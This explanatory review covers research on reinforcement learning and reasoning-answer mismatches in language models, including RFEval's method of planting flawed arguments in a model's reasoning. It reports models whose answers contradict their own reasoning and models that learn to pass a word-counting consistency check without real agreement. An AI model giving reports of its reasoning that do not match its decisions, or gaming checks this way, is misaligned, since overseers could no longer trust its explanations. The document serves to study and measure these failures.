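Some AI agents operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking or typing. A wrong click can be hard to undo, so Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *OS-Oracle*, trained a model to review each action before the agent takes it. The model takes the task, the earlier actions, a screenshot and the proposed action as input, writes a critique, and then answers Yes or No to whether the action helps complete the task.

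The model, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, first learned to imitate about 310,000 examples with explanations by GPT-4o. It then practised on the same examples by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model produces its own outputs and a reward makes the better ones more likely. In its basic form, this second stage used an *answer-only reward*, which depended on whether the verdict and format were correct, not on what the critique said. During this stage, the model sometimes wrote reasons that supported an action and then labelled the action wrong.

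After this training, the critiques agreed with the verdict in 90.5% of 738 test cases, so about 70 didn't. Wu and colleagues attribute the mismatches to the reinforcement learning, but they don't report the agreement rate before it, so some of the mismatches may already have been there. The 90.5% figure is also rough, because a program compared the number of favourable terms in each critique, such as "valid", with the number of unfavourable ones, such as "incorrect", and a language model judged only the ties. This method can miss a single objection that outweighs the praise.

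### How the reward works

Wu and colleagues used group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for training reasoning models. For each question, the model writes a group of outputs and a program gives each one a reward. The program then works out each output's *advantage*, which says how far its reward is above or below the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

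Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative advantage less likely. Every token in an output gets the same advantage, as *Hidden States Know Where Reasoning Diverges* (2026) points out, so training makes the reasoning more or less likely along with the answer.

Suppose the question is how many giraffes are in a photo that shows three. A right answer earns 0.5 and the right format another 0.5, the weights that Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026) used in *Faithful GRPO*. The model writes four outputs, all in the right format:

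| Reasoning | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts three giraffes | 3 | 1 | +1 |
| Counts two giraffes | 3 | 1 | +1 |
| Counts two giraffes | 2 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Counts three giraffes | 2 | 0.5 | −1 |

The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.25, which gives the advantages in the last column. The output that counts two giraffes and answers "3" contradicts itself, but training reinforces it as strongly as the output that counts correctly. Training discourages the output that counts two and answers "2", even though its answer follows from its reasoning.

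In the table, a model that has miscounted earns more reward for answering "3" than "2", so training teaches it to ignore its own count. Training teaches it to follow the count when it has counted correctly. This suggests that contradictions will spread most on tasks where the reasoning is often wrong but the model can find the answer another way, such as from a direct impression of the image or by guessing among a few options.

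If all four outputs had answered "3", every advantage would have been zero. *EchoRL* (2026) explains that GRPO then can't reinforce the output with the best reasoning more than the others.

Developers accept this crude signal because it works. DeepSeek-R1, the model that made the approach popular, learned from a reward for accuracy and format alone. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), DeepSeek-R1's developers found that they didn't need a second model to score the reasoning steps, and thought that the model in training might learn to exploit one.

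*EP-GRPO* (2026) estimated how often reasoning steps get the wrong credit. A language model judged each step in a trained model's solutions to 500 maths problems without being told whether the final answer was right. In solutions with a right answer, 6.6% of the steps were wrong but training would have reinforced them. In solutions with a wrong answer, 51.5% of the steps were right but training would have discouraged them. These figures don't measure how often the reasoning contradicted the answer.

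### Accuracy and inconsistency rise together

Kancheti and colleagues used this kind of training to teach Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that takes images as well as text, to answer questions about where things are in pictures. After a first stage of imitation, they ran GRPO for 1,000 steps and tested the model on seven benchmarks with about 6,300 questions in total. Average accuracy rose from 57.7% to 65.1%, but the share of outputs whose answer didn't follow from the reasoning trace also rose, from 7.4% to 26.1%. That share reached 57.1% on MindCube, a benchmark that requires combining several views of a scene.

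According to the reasoning in one trace, a lamp is closer to the camera than a pillow, but the model gives the correct answer, "pillow". Two models from other teams, TreeVGR and ViGoRL-Spatial, were also trained with reinforcement learning and had inconsistency rates of 26.0% and 16.2%, so the problem isn't limited to one training run.

The checker was GPT-5.4, which read the question, the trace and the answer but didn't see the image. It had to judge only whether the answer followed from the trace, not whether the trace described the image correctly. Its instructions counted a trace as inconsistent if it reached a different conclusion from the answer, contradicted itself or ended ambiguously. They also included a third label, "uncertain", for vague traces, but allowed only YES or NO as output. The 26.1% therefore includes some verdicts that the trace didn't support but didn't contradict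 either, so the contradiction rate is lower by an unknown amount.

Kancheti and colleagues report no human check of these judgments. They do report almost perfect agreement between two models (a kappa of 0.997), but on the different task of deciding whether answers were correct. Checker errors probably don't explain the whole rise, because a constant false-alarm rate would have inflated the early figure too. But if training made the traces vaguer, the checker would have counted that as growing inconsistency.

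The paper's abstract gives the rate as 24.5%, but its tables and conclusion both give 26.1%. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The lower number may be left over from an earlier draft.

Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, saw the same trend when they trained the same base model on different data. On 2,500 questions from five visual benchmarks, inconsistency rose from 6% at step 60 to 19% at step 140. It rose from 5.9% before training to 20.4% after on multiple-choice questions, and from 1.8% to 14.7% on questions with open answers. In one trace, the model worked out that X = −11 and then answered 10, which an answer-only reward would accept if 10 was the official answer. On multiple-choice questions, the typical failure was to reason to one option and then give the letter of another.

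Some of those cases may be false alarms. Jia and colleagues found that the text-only checker sometimes flagged sound outputs when the options appeared only in the image, because it couldn't match letters to options. It also had trouble with traces that gave a provisional answer and later corrected it in a few words.

Most of the inconsistent outputs earned no reward for accuracy. From the published percentages, about 481 of the 2,500 outputs were inconsistent after training, and only 155 of those (32%) had the right answer, compared with 59% of the others. Inconsistent outputs were therefore more likely to be wrong, as they had been for InstructGPT on reading questions. The reward may still have encouraged inconsistency, because when the reasoning pointed to a wrong answer, following it would have earned nothing, while a different answer had a chance of being right.

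The training data made a large difference. When Jia and colleagues trained the model on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic problems in plain text, inconsistency on the visual benchmarks fell from 5.0% to 3.4%, while accuracy rose from 49.1% to 52.0%. Answer-only reward therefore doesn't always produce more contradictions. In arithmetic, a model seldom gets the right number without following correct working, so the reward may favour following the working. In the same comparison, training on visual problems raised inconsistency to 8.2%, much less than the 19% in the main experiment. Jia and colleagues don't explain the difference.

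The same problem can occur in text-only maths if the reward is poor enough. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied training without official answers, in which a model is rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own outputs. Accuracy rose and then collapsed, and the model eventually gave the same final answer to whole batches of different problems. Those answers can't have depended much on the reasoning before them. The collapse didn't occur when the researchers applied updates only to the reasoning and format tokens. They didn't measure how often the reasoning and answers agreed.

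### Estimates from video questions

*GRPO-CARE* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2025) gives the highest estimate of inconsistency. The model watched first-person videos of everyday tasks and chose the next action from a list. After ordinary GRPO training, only 57.9% of its reasoning traces were consistent with its answer. In one inconsistent trace, the reasoning suggests moving the ball to the golf tee, but the model chooses hitting the ball with the club.

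GPT-4.1 checked whether the reasoning sufficiently supported the answer, so the remaining 42.1% includes unsupported verdicts as well as contradictions. Chen and colleagues give no figure for the model before reinforcement learning.

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, do give one, and their increase in inconsistency is much smaller. The paper, which introduces a method called ACRE, used GPT-4o-mini to check consistency. GRPO lowered consistency from 85.2% to 81.3% on MathVista, a set of maths problems with images, and from 82.3% to 79.7% on MMVU, a set of questions about specialist videos. Human experts read 50 outputs from each benchmark and also found a decline, from 88% to 82% on MathVista and from 86% to 82% on MMVU. Those declines are only three outputs and two, so the experts' readings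 confirm the general level of consistency better than they confirm the drop. RFEval, a benchmark for reasoning models, also compares supervised and reinforcement-trained versions.

Different starting points and amounts of training data may explain part of the contrast with *Faithful GRPO*. Huang's model was already inconsistent in 15% to 18% of outputs before GRPO, and its GRPO stage used 9,200 questions, compared with about 49,000 in *Faithful GRPO*.

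### Mismatches are not the price of accuracy

If a model could get more answers right only by contradicting its reasoning, forcing its answers and reasoning to agree should lower accuracy. Several of the teams tried this. Kancheti and colleagues required at least 95% of the traces with right answers to be consistent, and increased the weight on consistency whenever the model fell short. They ignored consistency in traces with wrong answers, since otherwise the model could have met the requirement by giving wrong answers that matched its reasoning. With this requirement alone, inconsistency was 0.5% and accuracy was 66.2%. The full method, which also required the traces to describe the image correctly, had 1.7% inconsistency and 67.2% accuracy.

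Jia and colleagues had a language model rank the right outputs in each group by the quality of their reasoning, and moved reward towards the better ones. The other three teams rewarded some measure of agreement between the reasoning and the answer:

| Study | Inconsistent before reinforcement learning | Inconsistent with answer-only reward | Inconsistent when reasoning also counted | Accuracy, answer-only | Accuracy, reasoning also counted |
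|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kancheti and colleagues | 7.4% | 26.1% | 1.7% | 65.2% | 67.2% |
| Jia and colleagues | 5.0% | 19.2% | 3.0% | 53.6% | 55.9% |
| Chen and colleagues (accuracy on the hardest test) | not reported | 42.1% | 17.6% | 46.7% | 53.4% |
| Huang and colleagues, MathVista | 14.8% | 18.7% | 12.5% | 70.4% | 71.5% |
| Huang and colleagues, MMVU | 17.7% | 20.3% | 17.2% | 60.8% | 65.6% |
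| Wu and colleagues | not reported | 9.5% | 0.4% | 66.1% | 65.3% |

Each team defined inconsistency differently, so the rows can't be compared. Inconsistency fell in every row, and accuracy rose in all but the study by Wu and colleagues, where it fell by six cases out of 738, which could be chance. The mismatches were therefore avoidable, at least in models of this size.

A badly designed consistency reward can lower accuracy without reducing inconsistency. When Kancheti and colleagues multiplied the accuracy reward by the consistency score, and the format reward by a score for locating objects in the image, inconsistency stayed at 19.6% and accuracy dropped to 63.5%. When they added the same scores together instead, inconsistency was 4.2% and accuracy was 65.0%.

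The answers may have diverged from the reasoning because reasoning initially made the model less accurate. Before this training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 64.2% of the spatial questions right when it answered directly and 59.7% when prompted to reason first. A model in that position can improve by relying less on its trace. After GRPO it scored 65.2%, only a point better than the original model's direct answers, so much of the gain may have come from learning to answer despite the trace. Nobody has tested this by removing the traces from the trained model's outputs and checking whether its answers change.

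Chen and colleagues attribute some of the mismatches to another part of GRPO, the penalty it normally includes for moving too far from the starting model. A trace is much longer than an answer, so the penalty mainly restrains the trace and leaves the answer freer to change. When they removed the penalty but kept the answer-only reward, accuracy improved and consistency rose from 57.9% to 70.0%, about half of the improvement that their full method achieved. Answer-only reward was therefore not the sole cause of the mismatches in that experiment.

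Another result doesn't fit the idea that models learn to contradict themselves because doing so earns more reward. Huang and colleagues examined Video-R1-7B, a model that another team had trained with a version of GRPO. On MMVU, 18.4% of its outputs had correct reasoning and a wrong answer, and 2.5% had wrong reasoning and a right answer. By that count, the model would have scored far better if it had followed its reasoning, and an answer-only reward should have trained it to do so.

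Huang and colleagues suggest that the penalty for a wrong answer also suppresses the sound reasoning before it, as in the giraffe output, where the model counts three but answers "2". That explains why good reasoning might become rarer, but not why the model keeps ignoring it. A simpler possibility is that the model never learned to turn its conclusion into the right option letter, and the training was too short or too noisy to fix this. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers judged which reasoning was correct, so the 18.4% may also be too high.

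### Agreement in wording

A reward for consistency can teach a model to produce text that passes the check without making its answer depend on its reasons. This risk is clearest in *OS-Oracle*, where the same program, which counted favourable and unfavourable terms, supplied the consistency reward during training and produced the final score of 99.6%. The model could have raised that score by using more words like "incorrect" before a No, even if its critique gave no better reason for rejecting the action. Kancheti and colleagues avoided this circularity by training with one judge, a Qwen model, and testing with another, GPT-5.4, but both judges checked only whether the trace agreed with the answer.

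Huang and colleagues used a test that is harder to pass by wording alone. They kept the model's trace, shuffled the answer options, and asked the model to answer again. If the model was using the reasoning in the trace, it should have chosen the same option under its new letter. On MMVU, the model trained only by imitation chose the same option 31.4% of the time, although GPT-4o-mini had judged 82.3% of its traces consistent. Many of the traces ended with a phrase such as "thus the answer is (C)", which passed the first check because the letter matched the model's answer. After the shuffle, C was a different option.

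GRPO raised the score on the shuffle test to 49.8% but slightly lowered consistency as measured by GPT-4o-mini. So whether answer-only training weakened the link between reasoning and answer on these questions depends on the test. ACRE, which rewards a model for giving the same correct answer before and after a shuffle, raised the shuffle test score to 74.6%. But its consistency on the GPT-4o-mini check was 82.8%, about the same as before any reinforcement learning.

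Consistent traces can also be false. After the full training in *Faithful GRPO*, only 60.1% of the model's statements about the images in MindCube were accurate, and it answered about half of the questions correctly. A trace can also pass a consistency check without being faithful, since the model may have chosen its answer from the image before writing the trace.

The models in these experiments were small, with 7 billion parameters or fewer, and most of them answered multiple-choice questions about images or video. A model can often pick the right letter on such questions without sound reasoning. Inconsistency fell after training on arithmetic problems, so large reasoning models trained mainly on maths and code may contradict themselves less often.

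## Reasoning models given a planted wrong argument

A model's answer can also fail to match its reasoning trace when someone inserts a bad argument into the trace. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) tested this on twelve open reasoning models with 7 billion to 120 billion parameters. *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had earlier tested models with similar interventions.

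RFEval contains 7,186 items in seven tasks. The models had to write code, solve maths problems, solve logic puzzles, check claims against scientific tables, answer questions about medical abstracts, choose the right legal decision, and judge whether a research paper should be accepted. For each item, OpenAI's o3 wrote a short argument for a wrong answer, with a subtle flaw such as a miscalculation or an ignored fact. GPT-5 screened the arguments and rejected 1,313 of the original 8,499.

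Each model answered every item twice, the first time normally. The second time, the researchers placed the flawed argument at the start of its reasoning, so that the model continued from it as if it had written the argument itself.

### The two tests

An ordinary output has a reasoning trace r, sometimes an explanation e, and a final answer a. After the planted argument r′, the model writes new reasoning r_new, sometimes a new explanation e′, and a new answer a′. For each part, o3 recorded a stance S, which is the answer the part supports, or "I don't know" if the part reaches no conclusion.

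*Stance consistency* requires each part to support the same answer as the part before it, or to explain the change. For two neighbouring parts, u and then v:

the link holds if S(u) = S(v), or if v identifies the flaw in u

An output is consistent (χ = 1) if every link holds and inconsistent (χ = 0) otherwise. In the second condition, the planted argument counts as the first part, so the model's new reasoning has to agree with it or include an explanation of what is wrong with it.

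*Causal influence* requires the planted argument to change either the reasoning or the answer:

κ = 1 if S(r_new) ≠ S(r) or S(a′) ≠ S(a), and otherwise κ = 0

A model passes the combined test on an item only if all three values are 1:

pass = χ(ordinary output) × χ(output after the planted argument) × κ

Han and colleagues call passing their test "reasoning faithfulness", but they acknowledge that the test uses only text and can't reveal the model's actual computation. They exclude items where the model's ordinary reasoning already supported the planted answer, because the planted argument would have nothing to change.

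### One question in both conditions

One maths question asks for a minimum distance. The right answer is 4, which is option A. The planted argument works out the square of the distance and so supports option C, 16. Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B, a model from Nvidia, produced these stances:

| Part | Ordinary output | After the planted argument |
|---|---|---|
| Planted argument | none | C |
| Model's reasoning | A | A |
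| Explanation | A | A |
| Final answer | A | A |

The new reasoning includes the remark that the question asks for the distance, not its square. This explains the move from C to A, so the second output is consistent. Without that remark it would be a *silent correction*, in which the model switches from the answer it argued for to another without an explanation. The output still fails the combined test as the formula defines it, because the reasoning and answer are the same as before, which makes κ 0.

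Han and colleagues quote a silent correction by gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open models. A man advertises an auction "without reserve", receives a single bid of $100 for a piano, and withdraws the piano. The question is whether the bidder can sue. The planted argument supports option D, that the auctioneer may accept or reject any bid. The model then considers option C, that the auctioneer may withdraw goods until he completes the sale, and writes that D is basically the same idea. It picks C because exam questions often use that wording, without identifying what is wrong with the argument for D.

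"Correction" overstates what happened here, since both options are wrong. At an auction without reserve, the seller can't withdraw an item once somebody has bid on it, so the bidder should win. Everything the model itself wrote supports C, which conflicts only with the text that the researchers put in front of the model's own.

### What the 49.7% measures

Of the outputs that Han and colleagues evaluated, 49.7% failed the combined test. Their abstract describes this as unfaithfulness in 49.7% of outputs, which is easy to misread as the rate at which reasoning models contradict themselves in normal use. An appendix gives the share of ordinary outputs that were inconsistent for two of the models, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, and the rates are far lower:

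| Task | Failed the combined test, all models | Items kept | Ordinary outputs inconsistent, Qwen3-32B | Ordinary outputs inconsistent, R1-Llama-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 75.8% | 63% | 4.4% | 12.8% |
| Maths | 71.9% | 87% | 0.1% | 12.1% |
| Medical abstracts | 48.3% | 91% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Tables | 42.1% | 75% | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Paper review | 42.0% | 47% | 3.3% | 34.0% |
| Logic | 41.7% | 74% | 0.3% | 1.9% |
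| Legal decisions | 29.8% | 75% | 0.9% | 1.9% |
| All | 49.7% | 73% | 0.9% | 7.4% |

The published breakdown of failures allows a rough estimate for the other ten models. Nine were inconsistent in at most about 9% of ordinary outputs. Qwen3-8B was inconsistent in around 30%, probably because it often wrote little or no reasoning for its answer to agree with.

Even these rates include cases that aren't contradictions. "I don't know" counts as a stance, so a model is marked inconsistent if its trace reaches no conclusion and it then gives a definite answer, although the trace only fails to support that answer. In the code task, the final program counts as "correct" only if it passes every public test, so a model could reason to a sound plan, make a small mistake in writing the program, and be marked inconsistent.

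R1-Llama-70B's 34% on paper review is still high for ordinary outputs. Across all tasks, 84% of the breaks in this model's ordinary outputs were between the reasoning trace and the explanation, so a reader who saw only the explanation and the decision would usually miss them.

By the same breakdown, about half of all failures came only from inconsistency after the planted argument, and about a third came from a lack of causal influence. Roughly a tenth came from inconsistency in the ordinary output.

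The stance labels seem reliable. They matched human readers' labels about 95% of the time, and o3's decisions about whether a passage had identified a flaw matched theirs 94% of the time.

### Differences between models and tasks

Failure rates ranged from 26.7% for Qwen3-32B to 73.9% for Mistral's Magistral Small. Size didn't explain the differences. Qwen3-32B failed much less often than the smaller Qwen3 model (26.7% against 58.1%), but gpt-oss-120b failed slightly more often than gpt-oss-20b (72.5% against 67.9%).

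Models failed most on code and maths. Han and colleagues suggest that an error is hard to sustain in these tasks, so a model has to return to correct reasoning, often without mentioning it. In law or paper review, more than one position can be defended, so a model is freer to follow the planted argument to its conclusion.

The paper review figure needs particular care because it covers less than half of the items, between 34% and 45% for most models. The planted argument always opposes the real decision on the paper, and the only stances are positive, negative and "I don't know". A model that misjudged a paper therefore already agreed with the planted argument, and all such items were dropped. This leaves mainly the papers that the model judged correctly, so it is unknown how the models would respond on the papers they misjudged.

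The score also depends on how finely the test divides the reasoning. In a pilot with two models, Han and colleagues checked every step of the trace instead of treating it as one block. Qwen3-32B's pass rate fell from 73.3% to 47.2%, since dividing the trace into more steps creates more points where it can fail.

### Reinforcement learning after supervised training

Two model families, MiMo-7B from Xiaomi and Olmo-3-7B from the Allen Institute for AI, have public versions from different stages of training. This let Han and colleagues compare models that differ mainly in how their developers trained them after the first, general stage. The table gives the share of items on which each version *passed* the combined test:

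| Version | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.33% | 65.87% |
| Supervised training only | 60.05% | 61.38% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 58.74% | not available |
| Supervised training, then reinforcement learning | 46.32% | 50.93% |

In both families, the pass rate fell by more than ten points when reinforcement learning followed supervised training. Han and colleagues attribute the drop to rewards based only on the answer. But reinforcement learning alone hardly changed MiMo's pass rate, so it doesn't always have this effect.

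The fall may not be a loss of consistency either. In the final MiMo model, 69% of failures were for lack of causal influence, meaning that the model went back to the answer it gave without the planted argument. Only 29% were for inconsistency after the argument. Reinforcement learning may have made the model better at recovering from a mistake, which is useful but counts as a failure on this test. Han and colleagues don't publish the same breakdown for the version with supervised training only, so how much of the fall this explains is unknown.

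They also scored outputs from four DeepSeek models with a reward for step-by-step reasoning from Open-R1, a public project to reproduce DeepSeek-R1. Inconsistent outputs averaged 0.67 and consistent ones 0.63, but in two of the four models the consistent outputs scored higher. The reward seems to hardly depend on consistency.

After adjusting for differences between models and between tasks, the correlation between accuracy and the pass rate was only 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.14 to 0.31). A weak correlation is expected with this design, because a model that openly follows a wrong argument to a wrong answer passes.

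### Is it wrong to ignore a bad argument?

One objection is that a model behaves well when it ignores a bad argument and answers correctly. Two of the published examples support this objection. In one, the question is how many algebraic structures of a certain kind satisfy a rule. Three do, but the planted argument wrongly excludes one of them. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B repeats the mistake, answers "2", and passes. In the other, the planted argument is about distance. Nemotron finds and states the flaw in it, answers correctly, and fails by the formula.

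Han and colleagues intend to count a model as faithful when it openly corrects itself. They print an output, which they label faithful, in which Magistral rejects a planted argument about police confessions and reaches the right answer. By their formula, this output can pass only if the model had supported a different answer without the planted argument. A test that did not penalize a model for returning to its original answer when it explains why would fit their intention better.

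The objection matters most for code and maths, where lack of influence accounts for more than half of the failures. The planted arguments were also weakest there. Human reviewers accepted only 13 of 20 in code and 15 of 20 in maths, compared with at least 19 of 20 in every other task. Some models may have ignored arguments that weren't persuasive.

A silent correction is harder to defend. Suppose the reasoning on the courier's loan opens with an argument that the court judgment rules him out, and the model then approves the loan without mentioning the judgment again. Even if the approval is right, a loan officer reading the trace couldn't tell whether the model had considered and rejected the argument or lost track of it.

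The location of the break also matters. If the model drops the planted argument at once and then reasons consistently to its answer, it has only rejected text it didn't write. Adopting the argument in its own reasoning and then giving a different answer is much closer to an ordinary contradiction. For gpt-oss-120b, 86% of breaks came between the planted argument and the model's own reasoning, compared with only 12% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

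Combining these shares with the failure rates suggests that roughly 10% or fewer of gpt-oss-120b's outputs had a later break, and roughly 20% or more of the DeepSeek model's did. Yet gpt-oss-120b failed the combined test about twice as often (72.5% against 35.8%). The headline score therefore ranks these two models in the wrong order on how closely their answers follow their own reasoning.

Outsiders usually can't edit the reasoning of closed models, so Han and colleagues instead showed GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the planted argument as an earlier reply in a conversation about a maths problem and asked them to continue. Claude passed 86.7% of the time and GPT-5.1 only 13.3%. GPT-5.1 often treated the argument as somebody else's and criticised it, which is sensible. Under the published definition, a reply that points out the flaw should count as consistent, so it is unclear why so few of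 GPT-5.1's replies passed. The researchers leave both results out of their main comparison.

### Reasoning and answers in six languages

Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Beg to Differ*, measured mismatches without planting anything. They gave six models from the Llama and Qwen families multiple-choice questions on subjects such as history, geography and politics, in English, Spanish, Hindi, Arabic, Ukrainian and Korean. The models reasoned step by step before answering, which produced about 65,000 traces.

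The researchers translated the traces in other languages back into English with another model, Command R+, and removed the final answer. A judge, Llama 4 Scout, then read the question and the remaining trace and chose the option that the trace supported. If that option differed from the model's answer, they counted the output as a mismatch. They also defined an inconclusive trace as a mismatch, but they kept only cases with a valid choice from A to D, which may have excluded some inconclusive traces.

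The rates below are simple averages across the six models, calculated from the published figures:

| Language | All answers | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.4% | 1.4% | 9.7% |
| Spanish | 3.1% | 1.4% | 12.3% |
| Ukrainian | 3.6% | 1.3% | 13.9% |
| Arabic | 4.9% | 1.5% | 18.2% |
| Hindi | 6.2% | 1.9% | 21.4% |
| Korean | 10.9% | 7.9% | 22.5% |

Mismatches were several times as common when the answer was wrong, as they were for InstructGPT's explanations on reading questions.

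For right answers in world history, the mismatch rate in Korean was between 44% and 51% in all six models, but below 2% in the other five languages. No other subject in Korean came near that level. Six different models are unlikely to share a weakness in just one subject and one language, so the cause is more likely a fault in the data, such as answer options that the judge saw in a different order.

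Ovalle and colleagues emphasise that the mismatch rate was at least twice as high in languages with non-Latin scripts as in English and Spanish, averaging 6.2% against 2.7%. Without Korean, the 6.2% would fall to about 4.9%. They also stress that models can reach right answers through reasoning that doesn't support them. But outside Korean, the mismatch rate for right answers barely varied by language. The gap came from wrong answers, which were more common in most of the other languages than in English and also more likely to conflict with the trace.

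The judge is the weakest part of the study. The human readers agreed with each other on 24 traces, and the judge agreed with them on only 15 of those. One published trace, translated from Ukrainian, is about where the population has grown fastest. It rejects option A, which says that Africa has the lowest economic growth, and chooses D, which says that Africa's growth is steady. The judge's explanation describes a region with significant growth, which fits D, but its recorded choice is A. The judge thus contradicted itself, and its error would cause a consistent output to be counted as a mismatch. When true mismatch rates are a few percent, even occasional errors of this kind could account for much of the total.

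Qwen3-32B was run with and without extended reasoning. Extended reasoning lowered the mismatch rate from 2.2% to 0.9% in English. The rate also fell in every other language except Ukrainian, where it rose by 0.1 percentage points. Han and colleagues also found a 0.9% rate for this model's ordinary outputs, although they used different tasks and checkers.

Ovalle and colleagues also had the judge label errors in the traces, using categories they had developed by reading examples. The most common were ambiguous facts (24%) and claims without evidence (23%), followed by illogical leaps (18%). Contradictions within the reasoning were less common. These labels describe flaws in the traces and don't necessarily explain the mismatches. For example, the judge labelled the trace about population growth as making an unsupported claim because it gave no data, but the trace clearly supported its answer.

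Other traces do not reach an answer. When asked what share of the world's population lived in poorer countries in 1997, Llama 3.3 70B reasoned in Korean that the share might be "40% or 55%" and that it needed more data. This reasoning would not support whichever option it then chose.

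## How a judgement and its label come apart inside the model

A patient's dose went from 15mg to 20mg six weeks ago. An assistant now proposes 25mg, with a return to the previous dose of 20mg if side effects occur. A grader objects that the patient's record lists 15mg under "Previous Dose". The assistant is right, because 20mg is the dose in effect before the proposed change. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* gave six models disputes like this one and asked whether the grader's assessment was "correct" or "incorrect". The assistant's draft and the grader's feedback were fixed texts, so each model produced only the final judgement.

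In a parallel case about a thermostat, GPT-5-mini explained that the grader was mistaken, which was true, and then returned the verdict "correct".

The model has to judge whether the draft is right, and then whether the grader is right about the draft. The grader always marks the draft wrong, so a model that approves of the draft has to answer "incorrect". GPT-5-mini answered "correct", which would have been the proper label for the draft. In the other published contradiction, the rationale also supports the draft and the label is also "correct". In both cases the label seems to apply to the draft rather than to the grader's verdict, but two hand-picked cases can't establish a cause.

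The study did not measure how often verdict and rationale diverged, but it does contain a hint. Among 1,310 wrong verdicts on correct drafts, a second model found nine whose rationales relied on the right reading of "previous". That reading makes the draft correct, so those rationales should have led to the opposite verdict. All nine came from GPT-5-mini, eight of them at its low reasoning setting, where it judged 200 correct drafts.

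Some outputs in the study only look like contradictions. Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with the grader that one draft was wrong but still called the grader "incorrect", because the grader had reached the right conclusion by confused reasoning. The prompt didn't specify whether to judge the grader's conclusion or its reasoning.

The required format put the rationale before the verdict. But GPT-5-mini can reason privately before writing either, so we can't tell from the order when it reached the verdict "correct". Studies of models' internal activations offer a way to investigate this.

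### One judgement, several output routes

Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, rated two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5 for similarity. When asked only whether they were similar, it answered "No". *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) proposes that such a model forms one graded judgement in a shared part of its network, called the Latent Evaluator, and that separate later parts, called Task Formatters, turn the judgement into a rating or a label.

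They looked for these parts in five models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 7 to 27 billion parameters. The tasks were judging grammar, entailment, sentence similarity, the sentiment of Yelp reviews, and the quality of chatbot responses. Each test used two prompts of equal length that deserved different ratings. The researchers recorded the activity of the network's components on both prompts, and estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the difference in the expected rating:

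expected rating = sum of (rating × probability of that rating)

importance of a connection ≈ (sender's activity on prompt 1 − its activity on prompt 2) · gradient at the receiver

The gradient measures how much a small change at the receiving component would shift the expected rating. The researchers kept the most important connections, then repeated the procedure with a prompt that asked for a label such as Yes or No. Connections that mattered in both formats were classed as shared, and the rest as specific to one format. On the grammar task in Gemma-3-12B, 3 of 17 attention heads (components that carry information between words) were shared, 9 were used only for ratings and 5 only for labels.

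In the first check, restoring at most 200 connections recovered nearly all of the difference in rating in 21 of 25 combinations of model and task. Gemma-3-12B has about 1.46 million candidate connections on the grammar task, and restoring random ones had almost no effect.

Switching off the shared part made the ratings collapse. In four of the five models, it also damaged factual knowledge less than switching off the same number of random components, with one exception among the tests. That is a fairly weak test, since the damage could still be large. Qwen2.5-7B's score on clinical questions fell from 78% to 48%, though switching off random components lowered it to 20%. In Gemma-3-12B, switching off the shared part did more damage than switching off random components, so judging and factual knowledge overlap in that model.

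The most direct test moved a judgement from one format to another. Feldhus and colleagues recorded the shared part's activity while the model processed a prompt that deserved five stars, and inserted it while the same model was processing a labelling prompt that would normally get the negative label. If the shared part carries the judgement, the label should become positive. It did so in these percentages of cases:

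| Task | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 100.0* | 91.7* | 25.0* | 14.9 | 0.0 |
| Entailment | 99.1 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 0.7 |
| Similarity | 100.0 | 5.1 | no result | 50.0 | 96.8 |
| Yelp reviews | 66.4 | 31.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| Response quality | 100.0 | 41.2 | 22.2* | 7.7* | 5.3* |

*26 pairs or fewer.

Qwen2.5-7B fits the proposal very well, because it turned the inserted five-star judgement into "Yes" or "Entailment" and never wrote "5". But in 11 of the 24 results, fewer than 10% of the labels changed.

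Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failures to the later parts of the model, which they say don't always accept a pattern recorded in another format. They add that entailment has three competing labels, so the inserted judgement may not push any of them to the top. The number of labels can't be the whole explanation, since Qwen2.5-7B changed its entailment labels almost every time and Qwen2.5-14B rarely changed its similarity labels, which have only two options. The researchers acknowledge that a failed transfer could also mean the "shared" activity is specific to a format. They consider this less likely, partly because pushing the activity along a single direction could still change the output. The mechanism is well supported in one model and plausible in the others.

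### A signal that survives a reversed question

In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) kept the case the same and changed what the answer words meant. They gave a model a question and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. In other versions they asked whether the answer was *incorrect*, or told the model to write "No" for a correct answer.

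The researchers took the model's internal state, a long list of numbers, just before it wrote the verdict. They averaged the states for correct answers and those for incorrect answers separately, and used the difference between the two averages as a scoring direction. A new state gets a high score if it lies toward the "correct" end.

They used AUROC to measure how well these scores worked. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance. Below 0.5, negative cases tend to score higher than positive ones.

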